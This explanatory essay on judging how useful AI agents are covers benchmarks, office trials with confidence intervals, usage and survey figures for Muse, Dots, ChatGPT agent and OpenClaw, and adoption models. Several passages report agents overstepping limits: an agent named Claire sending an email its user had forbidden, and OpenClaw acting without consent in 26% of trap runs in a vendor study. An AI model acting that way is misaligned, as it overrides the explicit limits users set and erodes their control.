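A combined score can hide different strengths. Jaeho Lee found this for the previous pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind in software engineering. Epoch's models also did worst on tasks that required judgment, which few benchmarks include. But the October pair was close on both the index and the office tasks, so the index still has some use. There are also few office tasks, and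 with one attempt at each, one or two unlucky failures could account for a fair part of the 17 points.

The gap between 65% and 82% may matter more than it seems, because missed requirements compound as failed steps do. An agent with a 65% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements would meet all ten 1.3% of the time. With an 82% chance, it would do so 14% of the time.

The result that no model passed any task understates what agents can do. Before the October round, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once agents can do them will always consist of tasks they can't do. For a forecaster, the number of tasks Epoch removes each year may be a better measure of usefulness than the average score on the remaining tasks.

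### A trial of one's own

None of these trials can tell a particular office whether an agent would be useful there. A small trial can, and it takes a few days:

1. List the errands people in the office did last month, and draw 20 at random. Anyone who picks them by hand will tend to pick the ones that suit an agent.
2. Write down what counts as a pass before the first run, including the price, the deadline and the help allowed. "Good enough to use without changes" is a sensible standard.
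3. Give the agent each request in the words a colleague would have received.
4. Run each task five times, starting afresh each time, and note the date, the model and the scaffold. For purchases, stop four of the runs at the payment page and let one go through.
5. Log every intervention, including logins and approvals, and the minutes people spend on instructing, checking and repairing.
6. Ask someone who didn't choose the agent to grade the results, using records such as the shop's confirmation.

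The second step matters because work can look better than it is. A researcher at Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.5 analyse some data and write an article about it. The article looked fine on the surface, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Someone without a fixed standard might have passed it after a quick look.

Suppose the agent passes 18 of the 20 tasks on its first run. The observed success rate is 90%, but the true rate could be quite different. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such trials. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

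*[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 20 this gives

*(0.996 ± 0.163) ÷ 1.192 = 70% to 97%*

The simpler formula in many textbooks would give 77% to 103%, which is impossible at the upper end.

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 out of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 20 out of 20 | 84% to 100% |
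| 90 out of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 out of 400 | 87% to 93% |

Whether 20 tasks are enough depends on the decision. Under the assumptions in the earlier delegation examples, supervised shopping was worthwhile if the agent succeeded more than 30% of the time, and 18 successes out of 20 are easily enough to show that. When a failure lost an hour, delegation was worthwhile above 80%. Even 19 successes wouldn't show that an agent exceeds that rate, since the interval would start at 76%. No result from 20 tasks could show that an agent has passed the 99.3% at which it made sense to stop checking.

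Five runs of each task make 100 runs, but they are not as informative as 100 different tasks, because an agent that fails an errand once will probably fail it again. If *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task, the runs are worth about

*total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]*

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 runs are worth about 33. The repeats still help an office choose which errands to delegate first. But five successes out of five on one errand are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, so someone should keep checking it for a while.

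Even if the success rate is high, the logged time people spend can change the conclusion. Suppose each of the 20 errands takes 15 minutes by hand, or 300 minutes in total. With the agent, instructions take one minute per errand, checking takes three, two interventions take four minutes each, and redoing the two failures by hand takes 30 minutes. The total is 118 minutes, so the agent saves about three hours. If checking takes 12 minutes per errand instead, the total is 298 minutes, and the agent saves only two minutes with the same success rate.

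## Reading usage, survey and spending figures

A company that sells an agent can observe millions of errands, compared with the 20 in an office's own trial, but outsiders see only the figures the company chooses to publish. The most common figure, the number of accounts, is also the weakest evidence that an agent is useful. The table ranks six kinds of figure roughly by how strongly they show that an agent is useful.

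| Figure | What a high number is evidence of | Level of usefulness | What can inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | People wanted to try the agent | None | Publicity, free offers, accounts switched on by default |
| Repeat use after a month | People find it worth returning to | Everyday product | People who only chat with it |
| Tasks finished | The agent does what people ask | Supervised use | Counting every task where the agent stopped without an error |
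| Money spent through agents | People trust it as far as the checkout | Everyday product, or unsupervised use if nobody approves the payments | Sales that an agent only influenced |
| Actions taken without approval | Users accept the risk of a mistake | Unsupervised use | Default settings, and harmless actions such as searches |
| Human work no longer bought | Agents replace people | Paid replacement | Job cuts the company would have made anyway |

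Spending figures for agents may count the fees people pay to use an agent or the value of the goods they buy through it. The fees are revenue for the agent's developer, but they may be for a subscription that also covers many other things. The value of the goods is usually larger, and most of that money goes to shops. Neither figure shows that a company has stopped paying people to do the same work.

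### Muse and Dots

Meta released Muse, its personal agent, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people had set one up. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he also said a quarter of adopters used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because people were buying more than expected.

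A quarter of 10 million is 2.5 million daily users, which is a lot for a six-week-old product. But many of them had joined only recently, so the figure doesn't measure how many people keep using Muse once the novelty wears off. The sample question about everyday products requires 40% of new users to still be buying in their sixth month, which Muse's first users won't reach until February 2027.

Zuckerberg's spending figure also leaves out the number of purchases. At one $200 purchase per buyer, the total would be $20 million if 1% of the accounts had bought something and $1 billion if half had. A few expensive purchases could account for the average, since nine orders of $20 and one of $1,850 average $203. The figures also don't show how many purchases the customer approved first. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that Muse can pay with a one-time card that hides the customer's real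 card details, but such a card works equally well with or without approval.

News reports can make an account total sound like stronger evidence of use than it is. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* said that more than 10 million people had "set up Muse accounts", while Fortune's headline said they had "used" Muse. An account total includes people who opened an account and never returned.

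OpenAI launched its rival, Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month, and opened it to $20 subscribers on 2 December, a delay partly due to cost. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI considered Dots too "compute-heavy" for a mass audience until its models became more efficient. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, such as ordering groceries or booking classes. The wider release and lower cost are good evidence that price is less of an obstacle than it was, but not that people want Dots, since a $20 subscriber also gets the rest of ChatGPT and may never use it.

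Users appear to supervise Dots' purchases. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) says that American subscribers can approve them through ChatGPT Wallet. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The same announcement says that Dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, so if OpenAI publishes a count of accounts with Dots, it may include many employees who never asked for one.

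### The decline of ChatGPT agent

The drop in ChatGPT agent's usage after its launch is a good reason not to rely on early figures. OpenAI launched the agent in July 2025 to do tasks such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the project, that weekly usage peaked at about four million paying subscribers around the launch. A few months later, fewer than one million used it each week. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

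The source's explanation was that people didn't know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also lists problems with speed, reliability and security. The fall in users is consistent with both explanations, but they lead to different forecasts. If people lacked ideas, an agent that suggests errands, as Dots does, could succeed without being more capable, whereas better models were necessary if the agent was too slow or unreliable.

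The usage share also depends on which users are in the denominator. The peak of four million users was about 11% of the 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT and used it weekly, but only 0.6% of all 680 million weekly users. OpenAI's internal goal was 10% of weekly users, so the peak fell short by a factor of 17, though it would have met the goal if only subscribers were counted.

In 2022 Kokotajlo suggested 100,000 daily paying users as the line between a prototype and a real product. If each of the four million subscribers used ChatGPT agent on just one day a week, about 570,000 used it on an average day. A question with only the 100,000-user threshold could therefore have resolved Yes in July 2025, even though ChatGPT agent was about to lose three quarters of its users, so the sample question also includes a test of repeat use.

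A cumulative account total would have hidden the decline completely, because it can't fall unless people delete their accounts. Suppose a product gains *s* new users a week and keeps a share *r* of its users from each week to the next. The number of weekly users levels off at

*s ÷ (1 − r)*

If a service gains a million new users a week and keeps 80% of its users from one week to the next, its number of active users levels off at five million. After a year, the company can announce 52 million accounts, although fewer than one in ten is active and use stopped growing months earlier.

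### Individual cases

CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco. She uses Fo, an agent from a platform called Wajo, to return things she bought online, and says she got $250 back. Fo also booked an appointment with her electric company, which she says saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes.

Roszak used to abandon such returns because they were too annoying. A comparison with human labour would leave out her $250 gain, since nobody was doing the work before. Dots also saved her 40 minutes. If it saved someone that much time once a month, the $20 subscription would be worthwhile for anyone who values their time at $30 an hour or more. At the old price of $100, they would have to value it at $150 an hour or more.

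Moneywise describes a less successful errand. Genet, who uses several agents to help run her household, gave one called Claire access to her inbox on the condition that it never send emails for her. After she complained about an email she didn't want to write, it sent one anyway. A count of actions taken without approval would include this email, although Genet had forbidden it. The two cases are good evidence that agents can do useful errands and can break a clear rule, but they don't show how often either happens, because people with ordinary results rarely appear in the news.

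### What surveys ask

Surveys can reach people who don't use agents, but the answers depend heavily on the question. The largest recent one, from the New York public relations firm Channel V Media, covered 7,675 American adults in June 2026. In it, 8% said they used agentic AI, 18% thought agents were a good idea, and 40% would let an agent do at least one everyday task (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). The firm sells help with how brands appear in AI answers, so it has an interest in finding that agents will soon choose what people buy.

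With a sample this large, the margin of error on the 8% is only about 0.6 points. A bigger problem is that the firm did not disclose how it described agents to respondents. Eight per cent of American adults is over 20 million people, more than twice the number of Muse accounts in October, yet the survey predates both Muse and Dots. Some respondents may well have had in mind an ordinary chatbot, or an agent they use at work.

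The 40% combines answers about many tasks. No single task attracted more than about 12%, the figure for booking a restaurant, and only 5% would let an agent buy a car. An "at least one" figure rises with the length of the list. If 5% of people independently accept each task, a list of ten tasks gives

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%*

and a list of 20 gives 64%, without anyone becoming more willing to use an agent.

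Conjointly, a market research firm in Sydney, surveyed 1,442 Australian adults in October 2026. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*, reports that 26% would consider using a personal agent, 51% would not and 23% were unsure. Half would not let an agent do any of ten tasks without checking first. A quarter would let it add items to a shopping list, 17% would let it reserve a restaurant table, and 7% would let it make a purchase.

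Conjointly also put the questions to 1,385 Americans. 32% would consider an agent, and 40% would trust it with none of the ten tasks. Up to 60% would therefore trust it with at least one, well above Channel V Media's 40%, even though Conjointly's question was stricter about checking. The launch of Muse may have changed some minds, but Conjointly's list also included easy choices such as the shopping list.

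| Survey | Who paid or published | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,675 US adults | Channel V Media, a PR firm | Do you use agentic AI? | 8% yes |
| 7,675 US adults | Channel V Media | Would you let an agent do at least one everyday task? | 40% yes |
| 1,442 Australian adults | Conjointly, a market research firm | Would you let an agent make a purchase without checking? | 7% yes |
| 1,001 US adults | Parloa, a seller of customer service agents | Would you embrace a system that resolves your issue nine times in ten? | 85% likely |
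| 1,001 US adults | Parloa | Do you trust AI with complex service requests today? | 13.6% yes |

Parloa's two results, both reported in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026), show how a vendor can find very favorable attitudes without inventing anything. The 85% figure describes attitudes toward an imaginary system that had already solved the reliability problem, while the 13.6% figure describes attitudes toward existing systems. A vendor can put the 85% in its headline. It can also survey its own customers, who have already chosen the product, or ask about "trust" without saying what the agent would be trusted to do.

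*Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026), a story that TechRadar tagged with the name of the consulting firm Accenture, gives an even more favorable figure, with 74% trusting a personal agent more than their best friend. But the same report found that only one in ten consumers trusts an agent to complete a transaction without approval, which is close to Conjointly's 7%. Questions about one specific act seem to produce steadier answers than questions about trust in general, and they are also closer to the levels of usefulness.

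Tangermann also cites a June 2026 poll by the Pew Research Center, which has no commercial interest in agents. Only 16% of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on society. The poll is a useful check on claims of general enthusiasm, but it is weak evidence about whether people would use agents for errands, since someone can dislike AI's effect on society and still have an agent return a purchase.

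### What people do with agents

Usage logs avoid the problem of wording because they record behaviour. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of a general-purpose web agent. It covered the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser between 9 July and 22 October 2025, and all but one of the researchers worked at Perplexity. They had totals for millions of users, a random sample of 100,000 users whose occupations they classified, and a separate sample of 100,000 agent users whose requests they sorted into 90 tasks.

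| Topic | Share of requests to the agent |
|---|---|
| Productivity, such as editing documents and managing accounts | 36% |
| Learning and research | 21% |
| Media and entertainment | 16% |
| Shopping | 10% |

Of the requests, 55% were for personal use and 30% were for work. Shopping for goods was one of the largest subtopics at 9%, but that includes searching for products, comparing them and looking for discounts. Product search and filtering alone appeared in 6% of all requests. These shares include requests whether or not the agent completed them, so they are evidence of demand but can't show how many people received a delivery.

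An average user from the July launch was twice as likely to try the agent as one who joined when Comet opened to everyone on 2 October, and made nine times as many requests to it. July users had about 15 weeks to make requests, while October users had three. If the study counted total requests, the extra time would account for a factor of about five. The rest probably reflects early users' greater enthusiasm, so multiplying their average activity by the size of a much larger later audience would overestimate total use.

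A follow-up by Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, comes closer to measuring human work saved. It compared pairs of sessions that began with nearly identical requests, one to Perplexity's search product and the other to its agent, Computer. The agent worked alone for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. The researchers estimated that the agent cut the time to finish a matched task from 269 minutes to 36, and the cost by 94%. These savings depend on an estimate of how long people would have taken with search alone, and no company in the comparison is known to have stopped paying anyone as a result.

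### How much people let agents do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the best evidence so far on approval. It uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and a sample from the same period of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented staff from reading it.

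New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. Part of the rise may be because people who had a bad experience with the agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

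The agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds per turn before stopping. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, a forecast based only on what models can do will predict unsupervised use too early.

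Of the API tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The second figure is small partly because it counts calls rather than whole errands. Buying the USB stick took four or five tool calls, and only the last one spent money. If every errand took five calls, 0.8% of calls could mean that 4% of errands included something irreversible. Long programming sessions with hundreds of file edits also lower the percentage. The 73% figure may miss cases where a person reviews an agent's work later in a customer's own system, where Anthropic can't observe it.

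Later figures on approval will be hard to compare with these. During the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on most paid plans have run without those requests by default since 14 August 2026. A higher rate of unapproved actions after that date would partly reflect users keeping the new default.

### Why programmers benefited first

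Software accounts for most agent activity in several data sets, though its share varies with the data source. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents through MCP between November 2024 and February 2026.

| Measure | Software's share |
|---|---|
| Downloads of MCP servers | 90% |
| Published MCP tools | 67% |
| Tool calls through Anthropic's API | Nearly 50% |
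| Users of Comet's agent who work in digital technology | 28% |

The 90% figure is almost certainly too high for agents as a whole because it covers packages that developers download, and someone who shops with Muse never downloads one. Stein also could not observe whether anyone used a tool after downloading it. The 28% figure counts people by occupation rather than by task, and a programmer may use Comet to plan a holiday.

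Programmers could test an agent's work and undo its mistakes, and they already had interfaces that an agent could use. They have long used text commands to run programs, search files and publish changes, and an agent could use the same commands without needing permission from a shop or bank.

Programmers can also build the tools they're missing, increasingly with an agent's help. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Shoppers can't do the same, because even an excellent programming agent can't add a checkout API to someone else's shop.

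### Whether coding use predicts other use

Coding use and other uses of agents did not rise together in 2025. If coding use were a good early sign of use elsewhere, the two should rise together or with a steady delay. Cotra had expected a consumer assistant to arrive at about the same time as half-hour coding ability, and it didn't. OpenAI's products allow an unusually close comparison, because the company launched its coding agent, Codex, in May 2025 and ChatGPT agent two months later. ChatGPT agent lost most of its users within months. Codex had five million weekly users by the end of May 2026, and in July OpenAI put Codex and a newer office product, ChatGPT Work, at ten million combined, according to The Next Web (2026). The ten million figure is the company's own estimate and does not show how many users pay or how many tasks the agents finish.

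Some people carry the habit over to other work. More than a million of those ten million used Codex for something other than software. But Yang and Yonack's data suggest that the habit spreads unevenly. Comet users mostly stayed with the same topic from one request to the next, and those who came to trust the agent with documents generally did not go on to book holidays with it. Over time, the shares of travel and media fell while those of productivity, learning and careers rose.

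Coding use therefore seems to be a better predictor of use in tasks that share programming's advantages than of use in general. Editing a spreadsheet is similar to editing code, since the user can inspect the result and restore the old version. A restaurant booking is fairly similar, because the restaurant confirms it and the customer can usually cancel. Rijo notes that Google's AI search has taken such bookings in the United States since November 2025. A non-refundable flight is easy to check but expensive to undo. Conjointly's survey results follow this order: 17% of Australians would let an agent book a table unchecked, and 8% a flight or holiday. Slightly more (19%) would let an agent negotiate a lower bill, which is hard to check but has little downside, so the consequences of a mistake may matter more to people than whether they can check the result.

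The shift towards tools that act is also less relevant to shopping than it looks. Stein found that such tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over 16 months, mainly because of general tools that control a computer or browser. People can use these to order groceries or to edit files, and the data don't show which.

A forecaster who thinks that shopping will follow coding can test this by setting a threshold in advance. New Claude Code users turned off step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions in early 2026, when this required changing a setting. The nearest figure for shopping is the 7% of Australians who said they would let an agent make a purchase unchecked, which is not equivalent because it measures stated willingness rather than use. A better comparison would be the share of Muse's or Dots' purchases that go through without approval, among customers who had to turn approval off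 themselves.

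## Why attention and adoption follow progress that people can see

Agents became useful to programmers before most people had heard of one. Then, in January 2026, a personal agent that one programmer had published two months earlier became famous within days. METR's time horizon rose fairly smoothly throughout, so measured ability alone doesn't explain the timing. One explanation is that people respond to the progress they can see:

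1. Most people can't interpret a benchmark score, so they judge an agent by what they can watch it do or try for themselves.
2. An agent that visibly completes a familiar errand therefore gets far more attention than one that only scores higher.
3. Attention brings users, developers and money.
4. These improve the product, which gives people more to see.

Most people almost certainly ignore benchmarks. Shoppers couldn't see METR's time horizon rise from one hour to 27 hours, but anyone can see whether a parcel arrives. The claim that attention improves the product is weaker, because an agent that never works can also attract users, developers and money.

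### Rogers on how innovations spread

The sociologist Everett Rogers named five attributes of new products and practices that affect how quickly people adopt them. The definitions below follow TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations*, a guide from Newcastle University, but the examples are new.

| Attribute | Meaning | Example for a shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | It seems better than what it replaces | It saves a few minutes on a USB stick, and more on a refund |
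| Compatibility | It fits people's values, experience and needs | It works in a messaging app they already use |
| Complexity | It seems hard to understand or use | It needs logins, permissions and a spending limit |
| Trialability | People can experiment with it on a small scale | Asking it to compare prices is safe, but giving it a card is less so |
| Observability | Other people can see the results | The parcel arrives |

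DePaul University's *Attributes of Innovations* adds that trying an innovation should not take too much effort or money, and that users should be able to easily tell others about the results.

Rogers was writing about how people perceive innovations, so in his account an improvement that nobody notices does little for adoption. This supports the visibility argument, but trialability and observability are only two of his five attributes. People could watch an agent buy a USB stick, try it for free and still go back to ordering by hand, because ordering by hand takes five minutes and they already know how.

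Observability also depends on who is looking. When an agent fixes a bug, a programmer can see that the program now passes its tests, but other people see no change.

### How steady improvement can look sudden

Imagine that each person will use an agent only if it succeeds at a certain share of errands. Say these required success rates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points. About two thirds of people then require something between 85% and 95%. The share of people willing to use the agent is

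*willing users = Φ((success rate − 90) ÷ 5)*

where *Φ* is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. At a success rate of 80%, about 2% of people are willing. At 90% it is 50%, and at 95% it is 84%.

The table combines this invented distribution with METR's measured trend. On METR's curve, each doubling of an agent's time horizon multiplies its odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. The table starts with an agent that succeeds at 55% of errands and doubles its horizon every 3.6 months.

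| Months | Success rate | Willing users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0% |
| 3.6 | 69% | 0% |
| 7.2 | 80% | 2% |
| 10.8 | 88% | 32% |
| 14.4 | 93% | 71% |
| 18 | 96% | 88% |

In the first seven months, the success rate rises by 25 points and hardly anyone becomes willing to use the agent. In the next seven, it rises by only 13 points and more than two thirds of people become willing. Someone who followed only the number of users would conclude that a breakthrough happened in the eighth month, although the horizon grew at the same pace throughout.

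The jump is smaller if people differ more. With a standard deviation of 10 points, 16% of people are already willing at a success rate of 80%, and only 69% are at 95%. People probably also require a higher success rate for errands where a mistake does more harm. Adoption would then come in several smaller jumps, one for each kind of errand.

So far the model assumes that everyone knows how good the agent is. If only some people have seen it work, then

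*actual users = share who have seen it × share who are willing*

In this model, if 5% of people have seen an agent that succeeds 93% of the time, about 4% of people use it. If a popular video raises the share who have seen it to 50%, about 36% use it, even though the agent hasn't changed. But publicity would add almost no users for an agent that succeeds half the time, because almost nobody accepts that rate.

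However, publicity can mislead people about the success rate because, as with the million-dollar test, they mostly hear about the attempts that worked. People who see a good video may well install the agent, then abandon it after a few failures.

### AutoGPT got attention before it was useful

AutoGPT is a good test because its popularity is easy to date. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023. In under a month it passed 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where many programmers share code. A star is a public bookmark that users can add with one click, without installing the program.

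Mowshowitz looked for things people had achieved with AutoGPT while it was number one on GitHub, and found almost nothing. Some users said it was good at market research. Most of the other positive reports described things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could already do, perhaps with less prompting from the user. The agent strayed from its task, got stuck in loops and left work half finished. He also noticed that people posted a lot about how amazed they were, but few showed results.

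AutoGPT may have caused excitement because people could watch it break a goal into tasks, put them in order and start on them. But Rogers's observability refers to results, and a list of tasks on a screen shows only activity. A forecaster could have distinguished the two with little trouble by asking to see a finished errand.

Mowshowitz still expected agents to matter. He predicted that for some time the most successful ones would be less general and less automatic than AutoGPT, limited to bounded tasks they were known to handle, with people checking for errors. This describes the programming agents of the next two years fairly well. He also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that economically important effects would begin in about a year, or whenever agents could use a model like "GPT-4.5", though a year proved too soon for agents that run errands.

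AutoGPT also shows that attention doesn't guarantee a better product. The company behind it raised $12 million that October, but the personal agents that became popular in 2026 came from other developers. Money and volunteers could improve the scaffold, but much of the difficulty was in the underlying models.

### Coding agents were useful before they were famous

Coding agents became useful before they drew wide public attention. By the end of 2024, Cotra's friends were already getting real value from giving agents tasks of up to an hour. OpenAI's Codex had more than two million weekly users by March 2026. Yet when OpenClaw, the personal agent mentioned at the start of this section, took off in late January, it attracted more Google searches than Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Searches are a crude measure of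 attention, since regular users don't need to search for a product's name. Still, the public was more curious about an agent most people had just discovered than about one already established in people's work.

Programmers adopted agents before the public was impressed by them, because they could try one on their own code and see the result within minutes. Adoption depends on what the likely users can see, rather than what the general public can see, and programmers are a small group. Public attention is therefore a late sign of usefulness in specialist work. For errands, it may be an early sign or a false one.

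### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. According to Fortune (2026), it can manage calendars, write emails and shop online.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Steinberger publishes the first version |
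| Late January 2026 | A post on the forum Hacker News brings it wide attention |
| 30 January | It becomes OpenClaw, its second new name in three days |
| 14 February | Steinberger announces a move to OpenAI and plans for a foundation to run the project |
| 2 March | It has 247,000 GitHub stars |
| March | China restricts its use in state agencies and banks |
| August | It passes 370,000 stars |
| 30 August | The foundation releases version 2.0 |

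At its fastest, OpenClaw gained 60,000 GitHub stars in 72 hours, according to United Nations University. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Growth then slowed to a little over 20,000 stars a month from early March to August.

A new model probably doesn't explain why OpenClaw took two months to get attention. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the first version of OpenClaw, and Claude Opus was one of its default models. The software improved over those two months, but the number of people who had seen it rose suddenly in January.

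Users could easily describe what they saw to a friend. One said that an agent had got itself a phone number, connected to a voice service and called in the morning to ask "What's up?" Users also sent more than a million agents to Moltbook, a social network for agents, which soon filled with manifestos and spam. There may have been fewer users than agents, since one person can create many, and posting on Moltbook wasn't a task anyone needed done.

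OpenClaw was also easy to try, at least for enthusiasts. Information Age attributes its popularity to people being able to run it free on their own device and choose whether to give it personal data. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the agent fitted into daily life more easily than agents such as Claude Code had on that scale. But some people bought a separate computer to keep OpenClaw away from their files, and Mac Minis sold out. One of the project's maintainers warned that it was too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

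*Agents Unleashed* also reports two million visitors and "millions of installations" within a few days. The installation figure looks too high, since nearly every visitor would have had to install the agent.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of use. It covers 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between 31 January and 26 April 2026. An AI screen judged that about 187,000 of them, or one in six, described the writer's own experience of using OpenClaw or trying to. Most of the rest were second-hand or had too little detail to judge, so the volume of discussion overstates use several times over.

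The researchers then had GPT-5 mini identify what mattered to the user in each post and whether the user got it. This left 73,093 posts.

| What the post was about | Posts where the user got what mattered |
|---|---|
| How well the agent did the task | 67.7% |
| What it cost in money, time or effort | 34.7% |
| Exposure to risk | 10.7% |

These are shares of posts, not success rates, and someone who writes about a risk has usually run into one. But the difference between the first two rows shows that many users were happy with the work and unhappy with what it took to get it. An agent in that position can keep its enthusiasts while most people decide it isn't worth the trouble.

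OpenClaw did worse in a test with tasks set beforehand. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) built a simulated world of shops, restaurants and people who answer emails for *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. OpenClaw completed 131 of 312 runs, or 42%. Three models with the researchers' own tools and a one-sentence instruction completed 50% to 64%. The researchers also set traps, such as a user who says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft without approving it for sending. OpenClaw did something the user had not agreed to in 26% of those runs.

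All five researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo. Fo performed best, completing 71% of errands and committing violations in 6% of trap runs. But Wajo also designed the errands, and OpenClaw had fewer tools than Fo, so the ranking needs confirmation from someone who doesn't sell an agent. Even if the test favoured Wajo, it would take a very large error to close the gap between 42% and the 90% that the average person in the model requires.

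The willingness model predicts no users at 42%, yet OpenClaw has many. Its users may choose easier errands than Wajo did, or enjoy experimenting. They may also check the results, which makes a much lower success rate acceptable. The bell curve therefore describes enthusiasts poorly, and a forecaster shouldn't take their arrival as the start of the steep part of the curve.

OpenClaw supports the claim that attention brings help. According to 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), a Chinese report on version 2.0, 933 people contributed to the release, 569 of them for the first time. The release contained over 16,000 proposed changes, about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. The new installer finds AI subscriptions the user already has and skips settings that can wait, which should reduce the complexity that put ordinary people off. But the rush of work overwhelmed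 the release process, and the project published no updates for almost seven weeks.

Share prices were less closely tied to the product. Fortune reported that a 14% rise in Cloudflare's shares was credited to excitement about OpenClaw. People used Cloudflare's network to connect to their agents, but the rise in its shares did not make OpenClaw more reliable.

### The case that institutions set the pace

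Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that people are slow to adopt agents because they haven't seen one work. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Cotra, he argued that an agent has to learn to handle unusual cases, and that much of this learning must happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

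He also distinguished tasks by how serious a mistake would be. He found tools that research a question and write a report more useful than web agents for shopping, because a reader can discard a bad report. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, people expected working agents within a week because they thought the models' ability was the only obstacle. They then ran into unreliability, prompt injection, missing context and cost.

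Narayanan had set out the wider view with Sayash Kapoor that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. In November 2026, after another year and a half of rapid progress, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities do. In their example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is whether testing can be made quicker.

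The same reasoning applies to office purchasing. Even if an employee watches an agent order paper perfectly, the company still has to decide who sets the agent's spending limit, who reviews its orders and who pays for a wrong one.

One of Cotra's three main replies was that training might transfer. If an agent practised on millions of games, programs and simulated tasks, it might need perhaps 10,000 examples of real work instead of 10 million, and the outside world would slow it down much less. Narayanan agreed that such transfer would count against his view. He said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world skill, such as planning weddings, almost entirely in a lab.

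She also disputed the description of agents as capable but unreliable. She thought they still lacked one or two abilities, especially noticing their own errors and learning from a few examples. Once they had those, reliability could improve across many tasks without a long effort on each.

Her third reply was that the companies might use AI mainly to speed up their own research and not bother with a great personal assistant, which would be much easier to build afterwards. The public would see little change for years, and then a very large one. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he expected much of the learning to require real users.

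Part of this disagreement is about whose adoption counts. Cotra pointed out that the most cautious adopters determine when AI has replaced every job, while the least cautious determine when its first large effects appear. The sample question about 100 small offices requires only 100 willing offices, so its answer would be weak evidence of how fast institutions change. A question about the share of all offices that adopt agents would test Narayanan's view much better.

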